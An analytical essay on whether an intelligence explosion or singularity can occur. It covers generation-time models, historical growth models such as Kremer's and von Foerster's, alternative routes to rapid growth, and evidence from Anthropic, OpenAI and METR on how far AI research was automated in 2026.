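In the standard model, improvement is continuous, so every gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of each round the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can have a mathematical singularity.

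His theorem has two conditions. First, the generation times must add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations. Otherwise only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. Second, capability must eventually pass every finite level. If it approached a ceiling, even infinitely many generations wouldn't take it to infinity. When both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level before some fixed date.

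Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described a process in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers work twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

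If computer speed first doubles in two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Real chip development wouldn't follow this pattern for long, because each generation of chips has required more researchers and capital, factories take time to build, and physics limits how fast a computer can be.

A mathematical singularity requires each round of improvement to get shorter fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the rounds take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their lengths approach zero but the total still grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if capability grows enormously in each round. If the rounds shorten only slightly faster than that, a singularity can happen even when each round adds less than the last.

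A minimum generation time therefore rules out a mathematical singularity. Suppose each of Solomonoff's rounds had to last at least a month. The first five would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one would take a month. At the end of year four, when the original curve goes to infinity, computers would have completed six doublings and be 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed would then be growing about 4,000-fold a year, so a minimum generation time may do little to make growth manageable.

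Ord thinks it very likely that each round of improvement has a minimum length. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those gains probably run out quickly unless the model itself changes. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can last three months or more. Companies could shorten this by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving an existing model, but nobody knows how far these methods can go. Requiring people to approve each new system would also limit how short a round could be.

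Growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching a mathematical singularity, and the two are easy to confuse. If a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and this pattern continues, its doubling time keeps shrinking but the measure stays finite at every date. Ord suggests that AI companies should have to report their generation times, because you can't tell from growth rates alone whether a mathematical singularity lies ahead.

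### An explosion that stays finite

If rounds have a minimum length and capability has a ceiling, an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Ord describes them as follows, assuming that each round improves capability by the same percentage until it nears the ceiling.

| Phase | What happens | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | People do all the research | Exponential, at today's sort of pace |
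| Growing automation | AI does more of the work and rounds get shorter | Faster than exponential |
| Full automation | Rounds can't get any shorter | Exponential, but much faster than before |
| Levelling off | Capability nears a ceiling and gains shrink | Slower and slower, until it stops |

Progress speeds up only in the second phase. The third could still be the most dramatic, because capability keeps growing at the highest rate reached so far. The standard model might describe the second phase well and then fail completely in the third, so a good fit in the second phase would be weak evidence of how long the acceleration will last.

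An intelligence explosion could stop short of the greatest intelligence that is physically possible. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could stop it, and so could some weakness in the AI that started it. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and neither would have to produce a system that is superhuman at everything. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't predict every chaotic system.

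### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that defenders of a rapid intelligence explosion haven't supported the assumptions behind their ambitious claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He adds that good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks can hold back a whole process, physical resources are finite, and large improvements in computing tend to bring only modest improvements in intelligence.

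Thorstad's objection about ideas draws on economic research into computer chips. By the 2010s, keeping chips improving at their usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This shows that β is above zero, but how it compares with λ also matters. Chips that double in performance every two years improve about a millionfold in four decades. If AI running on those chips had been doing the research, its workforce would have grown far more than 18-fold. The example supports Thorstad against anyone who assumes that a fixed number of researchers can keep up the pace. It is much weaker against a model in which the number of researchers grows as the technology improves, although more researchers wouldn't have paid for the increasingly expensive factories.

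Thorstad's evidence about intelligence includes chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady gains in programs' ratings. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this evidence. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every further 400 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. The same progress looks linear in ratings and exponential in odds, and there is no agreed reason to prefer one measure. The lack of an agreed measure is also a problem for the people Thorstad criticises, because it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

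The objections about bottlenecks and resources are harder to answer. Chan and colleagues suggest possible workarounds for bottlenecks, but they admit that the evidence on computing power is mixed and that there is no direct evidence on slow processes such as training. Ord also expects growth to stop at some point, but he replies that a model of explosive growth can be accurate over a large range of capabilities before it fails, just as an exponential model describes a population well until it becomes overcrowded.

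Thorstad's case is stronger against a large intelligence explosion than against a small one. For AI to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, the process would have to avoid every serious bottleneck for a long time. Estimates of r don't justify confidence that it would, since r may well be below 1. Making five or ten years of progress in one year would require much less. That could happen even if ideas kept getting harder to find and the process soon reached a limit, provided that automation made research several times faster at the start.

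## Could there be a singularity without AI improving itself?

Long before computers, human population and technology grew in a feedback loop, as more people produced more ideas and better technology fed more people. Writers on the singularity have also proposed other routes to it, including enhanced human brains, copies of human minds, and machines that build more machines. An intelligence explosion by definition involves AI speeding up AI progress, so these alternatives mainly help test whether a singularity in the other senses requires self-improving AI. Those senses are accelerating change, a prediction horizon and a mathematical singularity.

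### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled the human loop with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention also costs no more to make when more people use it, so twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast. The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus: population rises until income per person falls to a fixed level, after which only better technology can support more people. Population growth therefore keeps pace with technological growth, and a population twice as large grows at twice the rate. If P is population and k is a constant:

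dP/dt = kP²

This has the same form as Ord's equation for AI capability, with a power of 2. It implies that 1/P falls by the same amount, k, every year. Starting from a population P₀, after t years:

1/P = 1/P₀ − kt

The right-hand side reaches zero when t is 1/(kP₀), and P is then infinite. Since kP₀ is the growth rate at the start, the time left is always one divided by the current growth rate. A population of one billion that is growing at 1% a year would become infinite in 100 years. After 50 years it reaches two billion and grows at 2%, and 25 years later it reaches four billion and grows at 4%.

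The model roughly fits most of history. In Kremer's figures, about 125,000 people were alive a million years ago, and the population grew by 0.0003% a year. By 1900 there were 1.6 billion people and growth was 0.8%, and by 1960 there were three billion and growth was 2%. A rough fit could be a coincidence, so Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth, which is better evidence that population drove the acceleration.

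Charles Jones objected that ideas get harder to find. Kremer replied that even if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, dP/dt is proportional to about P^(5/3). The exponent is above 1, so the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois extended a curve of this kind into the future. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the previous 2,000 years (Popular Science, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) and assumed that larger populations cooperate better and therefore grow faster. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, give or take about five years. It implied that the population's doubling time would fall to five years by 2016 and to six months by the end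 of 2025 (Shendruk, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, 2026).

The date was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's 115th birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not expect an infinite population. According to Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026), he expected natural limits or deliberate controls to take effect first. He used the mathematical singularity to show that the trend could not last.

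Population growth began to fall short of the curve within a few years. The curve required the growth rate to keep rising, but in Kremer's figures it peaked at 2% in the 1960s and was 1.8% by the 1980s. Total population did not fall below the curve until around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). About 8.3 billion people were alive when the predicted date arrived.

The demographers Popular Science interviewed explained that population had boomed mainly because fewer children died, not because people had more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Education, paid work and contraception also gave women more say over the size of their families. Similarly, in a fuller version of Kremer's model, income per person rises when technology improves faster than population can grow, and at high incomes people have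 fewer children. People kept coming up with ideas, but the resulting wealth no longer led to a larger population.

The curve may also have fit a shorter period than its makers thought. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko fitted newer estimates and found that population followed this kind of curve only from about 1700. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic change as a universal law.

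If "singularity" means accelerating change, it does not require self-improving AI, because the growth rate of population rose almost 7,000-fold without AI. An equation can also contain a mathematical singularity without involving AI, although in this case the real process stopped following the equation long before the predicted date. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) suggested in his post *1960* that AI might restore the broken link, because it could turn money into researchers without anyone raising more children.

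### Enhanced people and networks

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in several ways besides a computer surpassing people by itself. Biologists might improve the human brain. People might become so closely connected to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or a large network of computers and their users might become superhuman. If the singularity is a prediction horizon, any of these would be enough, even if the new minds never improved any AI, provided they were so far beyond present minds that people's models of the world stopped working.

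Biological enhancement is possible but slow. A child born with an improved brain needs about two decades to grow up and start doing research, whereas an AI company can train a new model in months. A minimum generation time also rules out a mathematical singularity, by Ord's theorem. Connecting a computer to an adult's brain would avoid the wait for a new generation, but much of the improvement would then come from the computer. If the computer ran an AI that helped develop the next version, this would be recursive self-improvement in the wide sense.

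Networks of people and computers already exist. In 2010, Naam described Intel as a superhuman intelligence that improves itself, in a passage that the philosopher Magnus Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel's engineers use computers to design faster chips, which then go into the computers that help design the next ones. Yet Intel and Google grew more slowly as they got larger, and neither set off a singularity.

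This is good evidence that a group can be superhuman and improve its own tools without setting off runaway improvement. It is weaker evidence that no such group ever could, because Naam measured Google's growth by its revenue, employees and servers. A company's revenue growth can slow while its products improve as fast as ever, and computer chips did improve exponentially for decades. Intel's engineers didn't think faster when its chips got faster, though, so the human part of the self-improvement loop stayed much the same.

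### Copies of human minds

Hanson's alternative is brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain detailed enough to think and behave like the original. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If someone did, a company could copy a skilled worker as easily as any other software and run as many copies as its hardware allowed. According to Sandberg's summary, Hanson expected the number of workers to rise very quickly, total output to grow fast, and each worker's wage to fall.

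Hanson also modelled machine intelligence in general. In his model, computers at first make skilled people more productive, so demand for them rises. As computers get cheaper, they begin to replace people, and human wages fall along with the price of a computer. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as before and doubles in months, partly because a factory can make more machine workers as needed, whereas people take years to grow up.

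Computers keep getting cheaper in this model, but faster economic growth does not speed up technological progress, so the economy accelerates without AI improving AI. Creating emulations would not necessarily count as recursive self-improvement either, because their intelligence comes from human brains, and human engineers could do all the work of simulating them. Recursion in the wide sense would begin if the emulations designed faster hardware or better emulations, which their owners would have good reason to ask them to do.

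### Sudden jumps in economic growth

Hanson also proposed that the history Kremer had modelled was a few long periods of steady exponential growth with rapid transitions between them, rather than one continuous acceleration. World output doubled about every 224,000 years while people hunted, every 909 years once they farmed, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each transition took less time than output had previously taken to double.

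The growth rate therefore rose about 250-fold with farming and about 140-fold with industry. Another jump of similar size would make output double every nine to 16 days. Hanson thought such a jump might come during the 21st century, assuming that output doubles about the same number of times in each period.

Two earlier jumps are very little evidence for a third. The data also can't easily distinguish Hanson's description from Kremer's. A single accelerating curve fitted Hanson's series less well, but a model with several growth rates has more ways to match the data. Both descriptions rest on much of the same sparse evidence, because Hanson (2000) took most of his series from the economist Brad De Long, who used many of the same population estimates as Kremer and had to fill gaps in the record of output.

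If Hanson is right, farming and industry each caused a sudden break in the pace of change without AI. AI or brain emulation might cause a third, but the historical pattern doesn't show that the new technology would have to improve itself.

### Kurzweil's accelerating change

Kurzweil's model is about technology as a whole. Knowledge produces better technology, which helps people to gain more knowledge. He also assumed that people devote exponentially growing computing resources to the process. If W is the world's knowledge, N is the amount of computing and c is a constant:

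dW/dt = c × N × W

Knowledge grows exponentially when N is fixed. If N grows exponentially, the growth rate of knowledge does too, so knowledge grows doubly exponentially. If that rate started at 5% a year and doubled every decade, it would reach 160% a year after 50 years. Knowledge would grow very fast, but it would never become infinite in a finite time.

Sandberg points out that this result depends on the odd assumption that N grows independently of W, although more knowledge ought to help people build more computers. If N were proportional to W, the equation would become dW/dt = kW², which has the same mathematical singularity as Kremer's.

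Kurzweil himself doubted that growth would be that fast. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he said he could see little theoretical reason for knowledge to grow at a rate proportional to a power of itself above 1. The internet, he said, does not become twice as valuable to him when twice as many people use it. He thought its value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value is proportional to n × log n. If knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W × log W, it grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date. Kurzweil thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster.

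That is a good reason to expect a curve with a mathematical singularity to stop fitting eventually, but it gives little reason to prefer another curve for the years before then.

Kurzweil's historical evidence is also disputed. Theodore Modis, who studies long-term growth, listed major turning points in evolution and history and concluded that change was about halfway along an S-shaped curve, where acceleration ends. Kurzweil plotted the same turning points and concluded that their rate was doubling every decade. Sandberg warns that such lists tend to favour recent events, which people remember better and find more dramatic.

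The accelerating change described by Kurzweil's equation does not require AI to improve AI. Better computers could speed up work on medicines, materials and new computers while people did all the thinking. Automating the research would strengthen this feedback.

### Automating the economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), considered what would happen if machines took over more and more of the tasks in an economy. If they did every task in ordinary production, output would no longer depend on the number of workers:

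Y = A × K

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and other capital, and A is the amount of output each unit of capital produces in a year. If people reinvest a fraction s of output and nothing wears out, the capital stock grows at the rate s × A. If they reinvest 20% and A is 0.3, the economy grows at 6% a year. If technology then doubles A, growth rises to 12%.

Human researchers could supply all the improvements in technology. If their work made A grow exponentially, economic growth would keep accelerating, although output would stay finite at every date. This would be a singularity in the sense of accelerating change. Machines would make more machines, but AI would not have to design better AI, so the process would not count as recursive self-improvement even in the wide sense.

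A few essential tasks that only people can do would hold this process back. If a factory could make unlimited goods but needed human inspectors to approve each one, the inspectors would limit its output. Aghion, Jones and Jones compare this with an effect the economist William Baumol described, in which the sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Broad automation might still come before automated AI research, as some forecasters expect, but it would have to cover nearly all essential work before growth could accelerate without limit.

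Sandberg describes a model in which better equipment helps researchers find ideas, and those ideas help the economy produce more equipment. If the returns are strong enough, output reaches infinity at a finite date even with a fixed population. The equipment could be telescopes or chemical apparatus, so this model also reaches a mathematical singularity without AI improving AI.

### Better chips and more chips

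Forethought's alternatives do involve AI improving AI, but not only by changing software. AI could design better chips, which would run more capable AI. AI and robots could also build more chip factories, and the extra chips would support larger training runs. Forethought gives these estimates for each loop and calls its numbers very rough:

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective computing power |
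|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many more to make the chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

Effective computing power depends on the amount of hardware and how efficiently software uses it. Capturing all the sun's energy would make room for chip production to grow another billionfold. The estimated chances of acceleration don't account for regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so Forethought considers the real chances lower.

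The slowest loop has the best chance of accelerating because machines that can build everything they need can multiply. If 1,000 robots can build another 1,000 in a year, 2,000 can build 2,000 in the next. The number of robots would grow exponentially even if their design never improved, and any improvement would speed up the growth. This resembles Kremer's loop, with robots in place of people. Scarce materials would slow this growth, although Forethought notes that innovation has so far more than made up for such shortages.

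For chip technology, Forethought uses historical data, in which each doubling of spending on hardware research has led to about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. That spending covered experiments and equipment as well as researchers' work, so the return on AI's thinking alone would be lower. The return would also fall as chips approached physical limits.

Progress could therefore accelerate even if the software loop faded. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, advances in software and chip technology are not enough to speed up AI progress, which at first stays close to its early 2020s pace. Automated factories then gradually speed it up until computing power doubles in months or less. In another scenario, software improves quickly but stalls after roughly a thousandfold gain, and hardware drives further progress later.

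Vinding reaches a similar conclusion, though he is more sceptical. He argues that even a million times as many AI programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy, so the question is whether the whole economy can grow explosively. He doubts it can, partly because recent economic growth has not accelerated. That is reasonable evidence against explosive growth under present conditions, but weaker evidence about an economy in which machines do all the work. One reason growth stopped accelerating is that richer people have fewer children, and robots would not have that limit.

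Both hardware loops are recursive self-improvement in the wide sense, so they refute only the narrower claim that a singularity requires AI to improve its own software. They also weaken the case that the loop must be closed, because an explosion driven by software and chip technology could still depend on people to run the factories.

### Superintelligence by ordinary research

The most direct alternative to self-improving AI is for human researchers to build general superintelligence without help from earlier AI. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, says a rapid jump to superintelligence does not require recursive self-improvement. It reports that Yudkowsky once expected a self-improving program to cause the jump, but now thinks ordinary improvements by people may produce large enough leaps before self-improvement matters.

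A single change can have very uneven effects. Natural selection did not prepare human brains for physics or software engineering, but the abilities it produced work there too. The AI researcher Nate Soares expects that an AI system could likewise become capable in many fields at once, and this would not require it to improve itself.

Another reason is that steady progress can look sudden. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate, without feedback. Suppose it gains ten points a year on a scale where nearly all people score between 100 and 110. A machine that starts at zero scores below nearly everyone for ten years, then passes almost everyone within the next year. The model's weak point is its assumption that human abilities cover such a narrow range, since there is no agreed scale for measuring it.

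Recent history gives this route some support. People developed the language models of the early 2020s with little help from AI, so ordinary research and more computing power were enough to produce systems with broad abilities. No one knows whether they would also have been enough for general superintelligence, and no one can now find out by observation, because AI already writes much of the code at the companies that might build it. Recursive self-improvement in the wide sense would therefore come before superintelligence, even if it contributed little to it.

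A superintelligence that people built this way could create a prediction horizon at once. An intelligence explosion would start only when AI began to speed up further AI progress. The superintelligence's owners might use it for AI research straight away, and the explosion would then follow the superintelligence instead of causing it. If they used it only for medicine or engineering, there could be a singularity in Vinge's sense without any AI improving AI.

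### Does every feedback loop count?

A defender of the self-improvement claim could reply that almost all these alternatives are also forms of self-improvement. In Kremer's model, people produce ideas that support more people, and in Kurzweil's account, technology helps to produce better technology. Vinding observes that people have always used their newest tools to build the next ones. The mathematics also supports this reply, because a quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its size, and most models of faster growth make this feedback stronger.

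But the "self" that improves is different each time. In Kremer's model it is humanity, and in an automated economy it is the whole stock of machines. If any growing system counts as the "self", the claim is true of nearly every acceleration in history and no longer bears on whether AI must be involved. Even in the wide sense, recursive self-improvement must involve some AI, and the farmers and inventors in Kremer's data had none.

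A singularity might not require AI to improve itself, even if self-improvement is defined broadly. AI capabilities could rise past the human range at a constant rate, without any feedback, and the arrival of such a machine could still create a prediction horizon, a point beyond which we can't forecast events.

The reply is more convincing as an argument about what will probably happen. An owner of brain emulations, automated factories or a superintelligence would have strong reasons to put them to work on AI, and companies already use AI to develop AI. For a singularity to happen without recursive self-improvement, one of the alternatives would have to take effect first, or the AI those companies use would have to contribute so little that people would have reached the same point without it.

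## How much of AI research now runs without people?

AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and can run many experiments there by itself, but people still choose the research questions and decide which models to train and release. The singularity, which in this section means an intelligence explosion, could start while people still make these decisions if AI speeds up their work enough, so the pace of progress matters as much as who does the work.

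### Six steps in making a new model

The table shows who did what at Anthropic in mid-2026, mostly as the company described it in *When AI builds itself*.

| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Suggests ideas | Decide which problems matter |
| Designing experiments | Plans whole series of experiments once it has a question and a way to score the answers | Supply the question and the scoring, and correct the course |
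| Writing code | Writes most of it | Direct the work and review it |
| Running experiments | Runs, debugs and repeats them, often for hours | Provide computing power and step in when something goes wrong |
| Judging results | Scores them against a fixed test and looks for bugs | Decide which results to trust and when to give up on an approach |
| Approving training and release | Helps to keep training runs working | Make the decision |

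Anthropic compares Claude's progress with an engineer's career. A newcomer gets a specific task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out how to reach it. The most senior staff decide what the team should build next. Claude can now pursue a goal without being told how, but it is still much worse than people at choosing goals. This fits the shadow evaluations, in which AI agents did all the engineering for two research papers that experts then rejected.

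Claude does better at designing experiments when someone else has chosen the question. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak model does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. If the gap ran from 60 to 80 points, the people would have reached about 65 and the agents about 79.

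The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, and used about $18,000 of computing power. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, and a method has to work at that size to improve Claude's successor.

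Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. Its staff found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred the step chosen by the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the step chosen by Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

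The 64% win rate covers only moments when the person had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Claude is a better researcher than Anthropic's staff. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher chose well half the time, Claude would win about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because it compares models on the same kind of problem.

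Claude is strongest when a computer can measure success. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs won't speed up 52-fold. But the test shows that Claude is superhuman at this one part of research.

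Human engineers review Anthropic's code, but Claude writes it faster than they can read it, so checking has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change, and the company calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People still make the final decisions about training, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed in 2026 when they paused some of it after safety incidents.

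### How the companies measure automation

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its programming tool. The true share may be higher, because the tracking system misses some of Claude's work and the remaining code includes some that other software generated. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure also counts scripts and experimental code.

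People can still be contributing code when Claude writes a large share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. One fifth of that is 1.6 times the 2024 amount, so even the part that Anthropic doesn't credit to Claude could be larger than an engineer's entire output in 2024. Much of Claude's code is work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same.

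Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies a large gain. He found that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about concise code is doubtful, because people have less reason to keep code short when an AI writes it for them.

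In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". Claude's share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to the company's post on measuring the pace of AI development. "Leads" doesn't mean that Claude worked unsupervised, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index can be much lower than Claude's share of the code, because Claude may write all the code for a project that an engineer planned and led.

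Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. He concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. That is a long extrapolation from a short series. The share grew at least 26-fold in six months, but from 26% it can't quadruple, so its growth must slow, and the data don't show when. The last few per cent may also be the hardest, if they include choosing what to study.

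OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026, in a post called *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern". It used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A success rate that counts the assisted tasks as successes overstates how much the system can do alone. If 80% of tasks of that length succeeded, for example, fewer than 40% succeeded without help.

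The companies reported all these figures themselves, and the figures measure different things. Anthropic counts lines of code for one and judges who led a piece of research for the other, while OpenAI's standard is based on the length and type of task. Nobody can use them to tell which company is closer to running AI research without people.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic let METR examine internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

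METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks.

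Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

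METR also says its main estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, which AI learns fastest, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates have risen recently and scores on the index have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration applies to October 2026, and other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, so if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. At the low end of METR's range, a pace 1.3 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times, and at the high end, 3 times, to 2.6 times.

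Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't speed up a whole company equally. Even if the employees were right, Amdahl's law could explain the difference, since the company would go only about twice as fast if 45% of the work took as long as before.

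Other estimates of the gains are smaller. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median threefold gain in speed, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The difference makes sense if AI mainly helps people do tasks that weren't worth doing before. *My picture of the present in AI*, written by an outsider before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

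People outside METR and Anthropic can't properly check METR's conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

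Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks. The concern about risk is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

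Despite these problems, the report is good evidence that Anthropic sped up. METR doesn't profit from a high estimate, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The report is weaker evidence that the whole field is speeding up, because METR examined only one company and its estimate fell when it added other companies.

### How Anthropic's own estimates changed

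METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the possible answers too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

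METR also made the more general criticism that Anthropic had looked for full automation of research and overlooked the chance that AI could speed research up substantially before then, while people were still involved.

In the public version of its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research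 group says*.

Anthropic also estimated the speed-up in the system cards, or safety documents, for two of its new models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the estimate in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, was 1.5 or more. The estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's estimate was higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Outsiders who see only the released models may therefore not notice an acceleration until months after it begins.

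Anthropic's claim in August and METR's in November are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested. Anthropic was describing the speed-up that AI had caused, whereas METR's factor of two covers all causes. In METR's central figures, AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.8. METR's data also covered two more months, during which Anthropic finished training at least one new model. The evidence neither establishes nor rules out that AI alone had doubled the pace by October.

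### The thresholds for self-improvement

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities partly to prepare before AI research can run without people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. People could still make every important decision after a model reached that level.

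The framework's top level, "Critical", is much closer to a closed loop. A model reaches it if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an AI research scientist that outperforms people. Another would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic is far below a fivefold speed-up, but the two figures use different baselines and measures, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much further a company would have to go.

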